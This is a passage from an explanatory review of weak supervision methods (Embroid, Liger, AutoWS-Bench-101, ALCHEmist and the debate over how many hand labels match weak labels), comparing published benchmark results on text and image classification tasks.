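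The exponential term is valid only if the neighbours' answers are independent. If the language model mislabels a whole group of similar comments, the neighbours' answers are wrong too, and Embroid cannot correct the error. Guha and colleagues simulated this with two clusters of 500 points. As they concentrated the model's errors in one cluster, Embroid's accuracy fell, eventually below that of the original answers.

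### Results on 95 tasks

Guha and colleagues tested Embroid on up to 95 legal, scientific and general text tasks with six language models. The main comparison used three prompts per task. Embroid raised F1 by an average of 7.3 points for GPT-JT, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, and by 4.9 for GPT-3.5. To save money, the researchers ran GPT-3.5 on only 12 of the tasks, so the two averages are not directly comparable. Embroid improved on the original answers in 89.1% of trials with GPT-JT and 80.6% with GPT-3.5.

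Embroid also added to the gains from better prompting. On ten tasks with GPT-3.5, asking the model to reason step by step raised the average score from 76.3 to 80.1. Embroid alone raised it to 81.9, and the two together raised it to 85.4.

Gains may be smaller elsewhere. The researchers chose tasks for which sentence embeddings could capture the relevant information, and they balanced the classes. The language models were also much weaker than current ones, and a model that makes fewer mistakes leaves less to correct. Still, when GPT-JT's original F1 was above 80, Embroid improved 89% of tasks, by 4.1 points on average.

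Most of Embroid's improvement comes from the neighbourhood votes. Combining them with the original answer by simple majority vote gives 65% to 78% of the gain, depending on the language model, and the label model accounts for the rest.

GPT-JT tended to gain more on tasks where the embeddings were smoother, but the correlation was only 0.39, so smoothness accounts for about 15% of the variation in the gains. Choosing embeddings to suit the subject helped more consistently. Models trained on scientific text beat general ones on 92% of the science tasks, and models trained on legal text beat them on 77% of the legal tasks.

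Guha and colleagues also ran Liger, giving it the answers from three prompts as its sources:

| Language model | Majority vote | Plain label model | Liger | Embroid, one prompt | Embroid, three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Jumbo | 47.4 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 60.4 | 64.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 82.5 | 83.9 | 86.0 |
| Bloom | 54.6 | 54.3 | 55.8 | 64.7 | 69.1 |
| OPT | 46.1 | 46.3 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 64.2 |
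| GPT-JT | 69.3 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 75.1 | 79.0 |

Liger beats majority vote by only 0.1 to 1.3 points, and on average it is no better than the plain label model. The paper does not explain why, but a likely reason is that a prompted language model rarely abstains, which leaves Liger almost nowhere to extend votes. It must then rely on clustering, which helped less than extending votes in Liger's own experiments. Three prompts to one model will also tend to produce the same mistakes.

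Pretrained models are now common as labelling functions. For images, Tousi (2025) uses models that process both pictures and text in *Combining Vision Language Models and Weak Supervision for Nuanced Vision Classification*. When such models leave few examples without a vote, embeddings are useful mainly for finding wrong votes.

### What an end model can still add

Borrowed votes should matter less to a developer who trains an end model, because the end model can fill gaps in coverage by itself. The Epoxy results fit this. Borrowing added 4.1 points to the label model, while deep end models scored 2.4 points higher on average when trained on Epoxy's labels instead of the plain label model's. More than half of the end models' gain came from Basketball with BiT-M, and the other eight combinations gained 1.2 points on average.

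How much an end model can improve on its labels depends partly on the data. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, attribute the improvement to examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the weak labeller can use, and a hard one, which only the stronger model can learn. In the comment "check out my channel and subscribe", a rule that looks for "check out" supplies the spam label, and the end model can learn that "subscribe" is also a sign of spam. It can then recognise spam comments that contain only "subscribe". The researchers estimated which examples had both patterns and varied their share of the training data. In 19 datasets, a small language model labelled data for a larger one, and in nine, a label model labelled data for a neural network. Accuracy generally rose with the share of examples that had both patterns. With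 too few of them, the stronger model did worse than its labeller, and with enough, it approached the accuracy of training on true labels. The estimate is noisy because it relies on the weak labeller's confidence and on similarity between examples, and Shin and colleagues describe their two-pattern account as a simplification of real data.

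## What the benchmarks found against a few hand labels

Epoxy and Liger start from labelling functions that someone has already written. These are often easy to write for text, but hardly anyone could write a useful rule about the raw pixels of a photograph. In a blog post about AutoWS-Bench-101, Roberts (2022) gives the example of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to which nobody seemed to have applied ordinary weak supervision. Automated weak supervision instead uses an algorithm to generate the labelling functions from a small set of hand-labelled examples.

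But a developer who has those examples could train a classifier on them. In *AutoWS-Bench-101*, Roberts, Li and colleagues (2022) tested which option works better with 100 hand labels per task.

### The methods and the tasks

Snuba, one of the benchmark's three methods for generating labelling functions, trains a large pool of very simple classifiers, each using only a few features, on the hand-labelled examples. It keeps the ones that score well on those examples and gives each a confidence threshold below which it abstains. For tasks with many classes, Roberts and colleagues ran both a standard version, in which each function can vote for only one class, and a "multipolar" version, in which it can vote for any.

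Interactive Weak Supervision (IWS) also starts with a pool of candidates. It was designed to show some to a person and learn from their judgements which others to keep. Roberts and colleagues mostly replaced the person with an automatic rule. When they used a person instead on three tasks, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 97.5% on one, fell from 60.3% to 56.8% on another and barely changed on the third.

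GOGGLES relies most directly on smoothness. It measures how similar every pair of examples is, groups the examples into clusters, and uses the hand labels only to decide which class each cluster represents. It labels every example rather than abstaining on some.

Four of the ten tasks use images: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), and two altered versions of MNIST, one with the digits projected onto a sphere and back, the other with the pixels scrambled in a fixed order. Three more come from fields where weak supervision was rare: classifying heart recordings (ECG), identifying turbulence in simulated fluid flows (Navier-Stokes), and detecting malicious Windows program files (EMBER). The last three use text and involve detecting YouTube spam and classifying the sentiment of Yelp and IMDb reviews.

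Roberts and colleagues gave each method four kinds of features:

- the raw data
- the raw data compressed to 100 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA)
- the output of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network
- CLIP's scores for how well an example matches a description of each class

For text, the "raw" features were already BERT embeddings. The few-shot baseline was logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained on the same 100 labels and features. Another baseline, zero-shot CLIP, uses no hand labels and picks the class whose description best fits the image.

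### Hand labels led on seven of ten tasks

The few-shot baseline has the highest accuracy on seven tasks, and automated methods lead on CIFAR-10, Spherical MNIST and EMBER. The table gives the best few-shot score for each task beside the score of the most accurate automated method. The last column shows that method's accuracy multiplied by its coverage.

| Task | Few-shot baseline | Most accurate automated method | Accuracy | Coverage | Correct labels, as a share of all examples |
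|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 79.7 | IWS, CLIP | 68.9 | 27.6 | 19.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.6 | IWS, CLIP | 78.9 | 72.4 | 57.1 |
| Spherical MNIST | 25.4 | Snuba, CLIP | 31.0 | 15.2 | 4.7 |
| Permuted MNIST | 73.1 | Multipolar Snuba, PCA | 56.3 | 34.7 | 19.5 |
| ECG | 47.0 | IWS, ResNet-18 | 42.4 | 61.1 | 25.9 |
| Navier-Stokes | 100.0 | Snuba, ResNet-18 | 97.7 | 100.0 | 97.7 |
| EMBER | 74.9 | Multipolar Snuba, ResNet-18 | 75.6 | 100.0 | 75.6 |
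| YouTube | 89.2 | IWS, ResNet-18 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 78.4 |
| Yelp | 78.7 | Multipolar Snuba, PCA | 72.2 | 100.0 | 72.2 |
| IMDb | 64.7 | Multipolar Snuba, raw (BERT) | 60.7 | 100.0 | 60.7 |

*All figures are percentages.*

The accuracy figures must exclude the examples on which a method abstains. On MNIST, IWS labels only 27.6% of the examples, but its reported accuracy is 68.9%. If the unlabeled examples counted as errors, its accuracy could be at most 27.6%, and guessing their digits at random would raise that maximum to only about 35%.

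Measuring accuracy over every example removes two of the automated methods' three wins. On CIFAR-10, IWS labels 57.1% of all images correctly, while zero-shot CLIP gets 69.9% right without any hand labels. On Spherical MNIST, Snuba correctly labels 4.7% of the data, less than random guessing would. Choosing the automated method by its share of correct labels would improve some results. On MNIST, for example, Snuba with CLIP labels 50.7% of all examples correctly. But automated methods would still lead only on EMBER, by 0.7 points.

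That lead is also the gap between the best of twelve automated combinations and the best of three few-shot classifiers. Both were picked by test score, which favours the side with more entries.

Multiplying by coverage counts a missing label as a wrong one, which is harsh because a missing label does less damage. A developer can leave unlabelled images out of the training set or label them some other way. If zero-shot CLIP were right on more than 46% of the CIFAR-10 images that IWS skipped, using it to label them would give better results than using zero-shot CLIP alone. But the few-shot baseline could also skip the images with its least confident predictions, which would probably raise its accuracy.

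Roberts and colleagues scored the label model's output directly, without training an end model on it. An end model might have raised the scores, as it did in the Snorkel tutorial, so the benchmark may understate how well automated weak supervision can perform.

Raising the number of hand labels from 100 to 1,000 did not improve Snuba's results on MNIST with raw pixels, so Roberts and colleagues attributed its poor performance to the algorithm rather than a shortage of labels. Letting each function use more features helped, but only up to about four.

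### Pretrained features helped on familiar data

CLIP made the largest difference on CIFAR-10, whose photographs resemble the images CLIP was trained on. The automated methods reached 54% to 79% accuracy with CLIP's scores and at most 22% with any other features. On MNIST the effect was mixed, and on the text tasks CLIP usually did worse than BERT. CLIP cannot process the heart recordings or the data on program files.

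Scrambling the pixels of MNIST shows how much a pretrained representation depends on familiar input. Logistic regression on raw pixels gets 73.0% with or without the scrambling, because it ignores how the pixels are arranged. Logistic regression on ResNet-18 features drops from 79.7% to 34.9%. Yet the same network, pretrained on ordinary photographs, raises the few-shot score on the fluid flows from 63.2% to 100%, so it is hard to tell in advance which data are familiar enough.

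CLIP also tended to reduce coverage. On Permuted MNIST, Snuba labelled 13% of the examples with CLIP and at least 81% with each of the other features. On IMDb, it labelled 27% with CLIP and 100% with each of the others.

These results are weak evidence about embeddings in general, because Roberts and colleagues used only CLIP's class scores. Each example therefore had ten features on a ten-class task and two on a binary one. IWS needs more than two features to build its pool, so it could not run with CLIP on any binary task. The few-shot baseline also made poor use of the scores, reaching 35.8% on MNIST, where choosing the class with the highest score gives 58.2%. The benchmark did not test Liger, which measures distances in the full embedding.

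### Generated rules against written ones

Roberts and colleagues also compared Snuba with hand-written rules on the Basketball videos. The hand-written rules scored an F1 of 43.2, while Snuba's generated rules scored 62.6, close to the 65.0 from full supervision. Combining both sets gave 61.4, slightly worse than Snuba alone. The comparison favours Snuba because it learned from hand labels, and it doesn't include a classifier trained on the same labels.

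On YouTube spam, however, written rules did better than the automated methods. The best automated method reached 78.4%, while the ten written rules in the Snorkel tutorial, which uses the same collection of comments, reached 86.0% with a label model and 94.4% with an end model. The few-shot baseline falls between those two at 89.2%. It is much easier to name the words that spammers use than to describe a basketball game by the positions of detected objects, so an algorithm has more room to improve on written rules for basketball.

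### How quickly hand labels catch up

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) raised a broader objection in *Weaker Than You Think*. Many weak supervision methods use hand-labelled validation examples to choose their settings or decide when to stop training. The researchers asked what would happen if a developer trained on those examples instead.

The researchers tested five ways of training an end model on weak labels, using eight English text datasets from WRENCH, an earlier weak supervision benchmark. Each method started from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. Fine-tuning RoBERTa directly on the full hand-labeled validation sets, which held between 178 and 12,000 examples, beat every weak supervision method in almost all cases. Without the hand labels, the weak supervision methods did little or no better than the weak labels they had trained on.

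The weak supervision methods made most of their gains with about 30 validation examples per class and did not need thousands. COSINE, one of the strongest, was ahead with fewer than five hand labels per class, but fine-tuning directly on the hand labels had usually overtaken it by 10 to 20 per class. For finding names in text, fine-tuning moved ahead with at most 50 labeled sentences on one dataset and about 400 on another.

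The result is 10 to 20 labels per class, so the total depends on the number of classes. That means 20 to 40 labels for deciding whether a review is positive, but 100 to 200 for ChemProt, a task with ten kinds of relation between chemicals and proteins. People sometimes shorten the result to "50 labels", which hides this difference.

A developer can also use both kinds of label. Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa first on the weak labels and then on the hand labels. This simple method matched or beat more elaborate ones given the same extra training. With 50 hand labels per class, however, starting with weak labels improved performance by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

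The extra hand labels helped most when they contradicted the weak ones. Performance was best when about half of them agreed with the weak labels, and it fell substantially when more than 70% did. This suggests using a small labelling budget for examples where the rules are likely to be wrong, such as those with conflicting votes.

The objection also applies to Liger's development sets, but it is weaker for tasks without good pretrained models. Zhu and colleagues note that weak supervision may do better in languages without a strong pretrained model, because a few hand labels would help less there.

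### Tasks with many classes

Zhang and colleagues, including Sala, replied in *Stronger Than You Think* with a benchmark called BoxWRENCH. They argue that older benchmarks use tasks that are too simple and rules that are often badly written. BoxWRENCH's tasks have more classes and less even class sizes, and they require more expert knowledge.

The results partly support Zhu and colleagues. The crossover point was below 200 hand labels on four of six older datasets, but above 1,000 on Banking77, which has 77 types of customer questions to a bank, and on Amazon31, which has 31 classes.

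The two papers' results differ less when labels are counted per class. A thousand labels spread over 77 classes is 13 per class, within the range Zhu and colleagues found. For Amazon31, it is 32 per class, somewhat above that range. Much of weak supervision's advantage on these tasks may therefore come from the number of classes, since a hand-labelled set needs examples of every class.

Hand labeling takes more labels when classes are uneven. If a class makes up 0.5% of the data, a developer has to label about 2,000 random examples to find ten members of it. A developer who knows that customers report a lost card in a few standard phrases can instead write a rule that targets those phrases directly, without reading thousands of other questions.

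The time it takes to label a thousand examples depends on the task. At ten seconds each, it takes less than three hours, which may be quicker than writing and testing rules for 77 classes. A specialist reading contracts might need five minutes each, or 83 hours in total. Zhu and colleagues add that good rules are expensive too, because they need someone who understands the subject and can also program.

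### Pretraining helps both sides

The end models in these comparisons are pretrained, which makes weak labels more useful. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million, 10 million and 100 billion words, training each on weak labels only. The models with little pretraining soon learned the rules' mistakes. Early in training, the model with the most pretraining predicted the true labels better than it predicted the weak labels, but it also learned the mistakes if trained too long.

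The same pretraining also lets a classifier learn from ten hand-labeled examples per class. A better representation therefore improves both that classifier and weak supervision, so the number of hand labels needed to match weak supervision can rise or fall. With CLIP on Basketball, the hand-label classifier gained more than weak supervision did. To see this, both methods have to be tested with each embedding.

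### Language models that write the rules

Language models can now do much of the work of writing labelling functions. In *The ALCHEmist*, another paper from Sala's group, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write ten short labelling programs for each of eight text tasks. They used Snorkel to combine the programs' votes into labels, then trained a small neural network on them. For comparison, they had GPT-3.5 label every example directly and trained the same kind of network on those labels. Having GPT-3.5 write programs instead cut the total cost from about $26 to 4 cents.

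The programs improved results on five of the eight tasks. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.9%, but that figure matches the relative gain on those five tasks alone. Across all eight, the average gain is 0.7 percentage points. Results rose 25 points on sorting medical documents by cancer type and fell 27 points on Yelp reviews, where sentiment is harder to capture with keywords.

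Stronger models wrote better programs. On the four tasks that also had hand-written rules, GPT-4's programs covered at least 99% of the examples and beat the hand-written rules by 2 to 6 points. On Yelp, GPT-4's programs led to 82% accuracy, compared with 57% for GPT-3.5's and 76% for the hand-written rules.

Three of these tasks also appear in AutoWS-Bench-101. GPT-4's programs led to 89% accuracy on YouTube, 82% on Yelp and 75% on IMDb, while 100 hand labels with BERT embeddings gave 89%, 79% and 65%. The classifiers differ, and newer embeddings would probably raise the hand-label scores, but the programs needed no hand labels.

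Images remain harder to label with code. On a task of telling land birds from water birds, one program that GPT-4o wrote for raw pixels compared the amounts of blue and green, which often reflect the background rather than the bird. Together, GPT-4o's pixel-based programs reached 39.5% accuracy. When Huang and colleagues gave the programs CLIP's scores for features such as webbed feet instead of pixels, accuracy rose to 80.5%, slightly below the 82.0% from using the same version of CLIP to predict the class directly.

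Tousi had newer open models, including versions of LLaVA with 7 to 34 billion parameters, vote on the images directly instead of using programs. On hateful memes and satellite images, the end model was more accurate than the models that had labelled its training data. The main comparison was with other methods that classify images without task-specific training, so it does not give a crossover point for these newer models.
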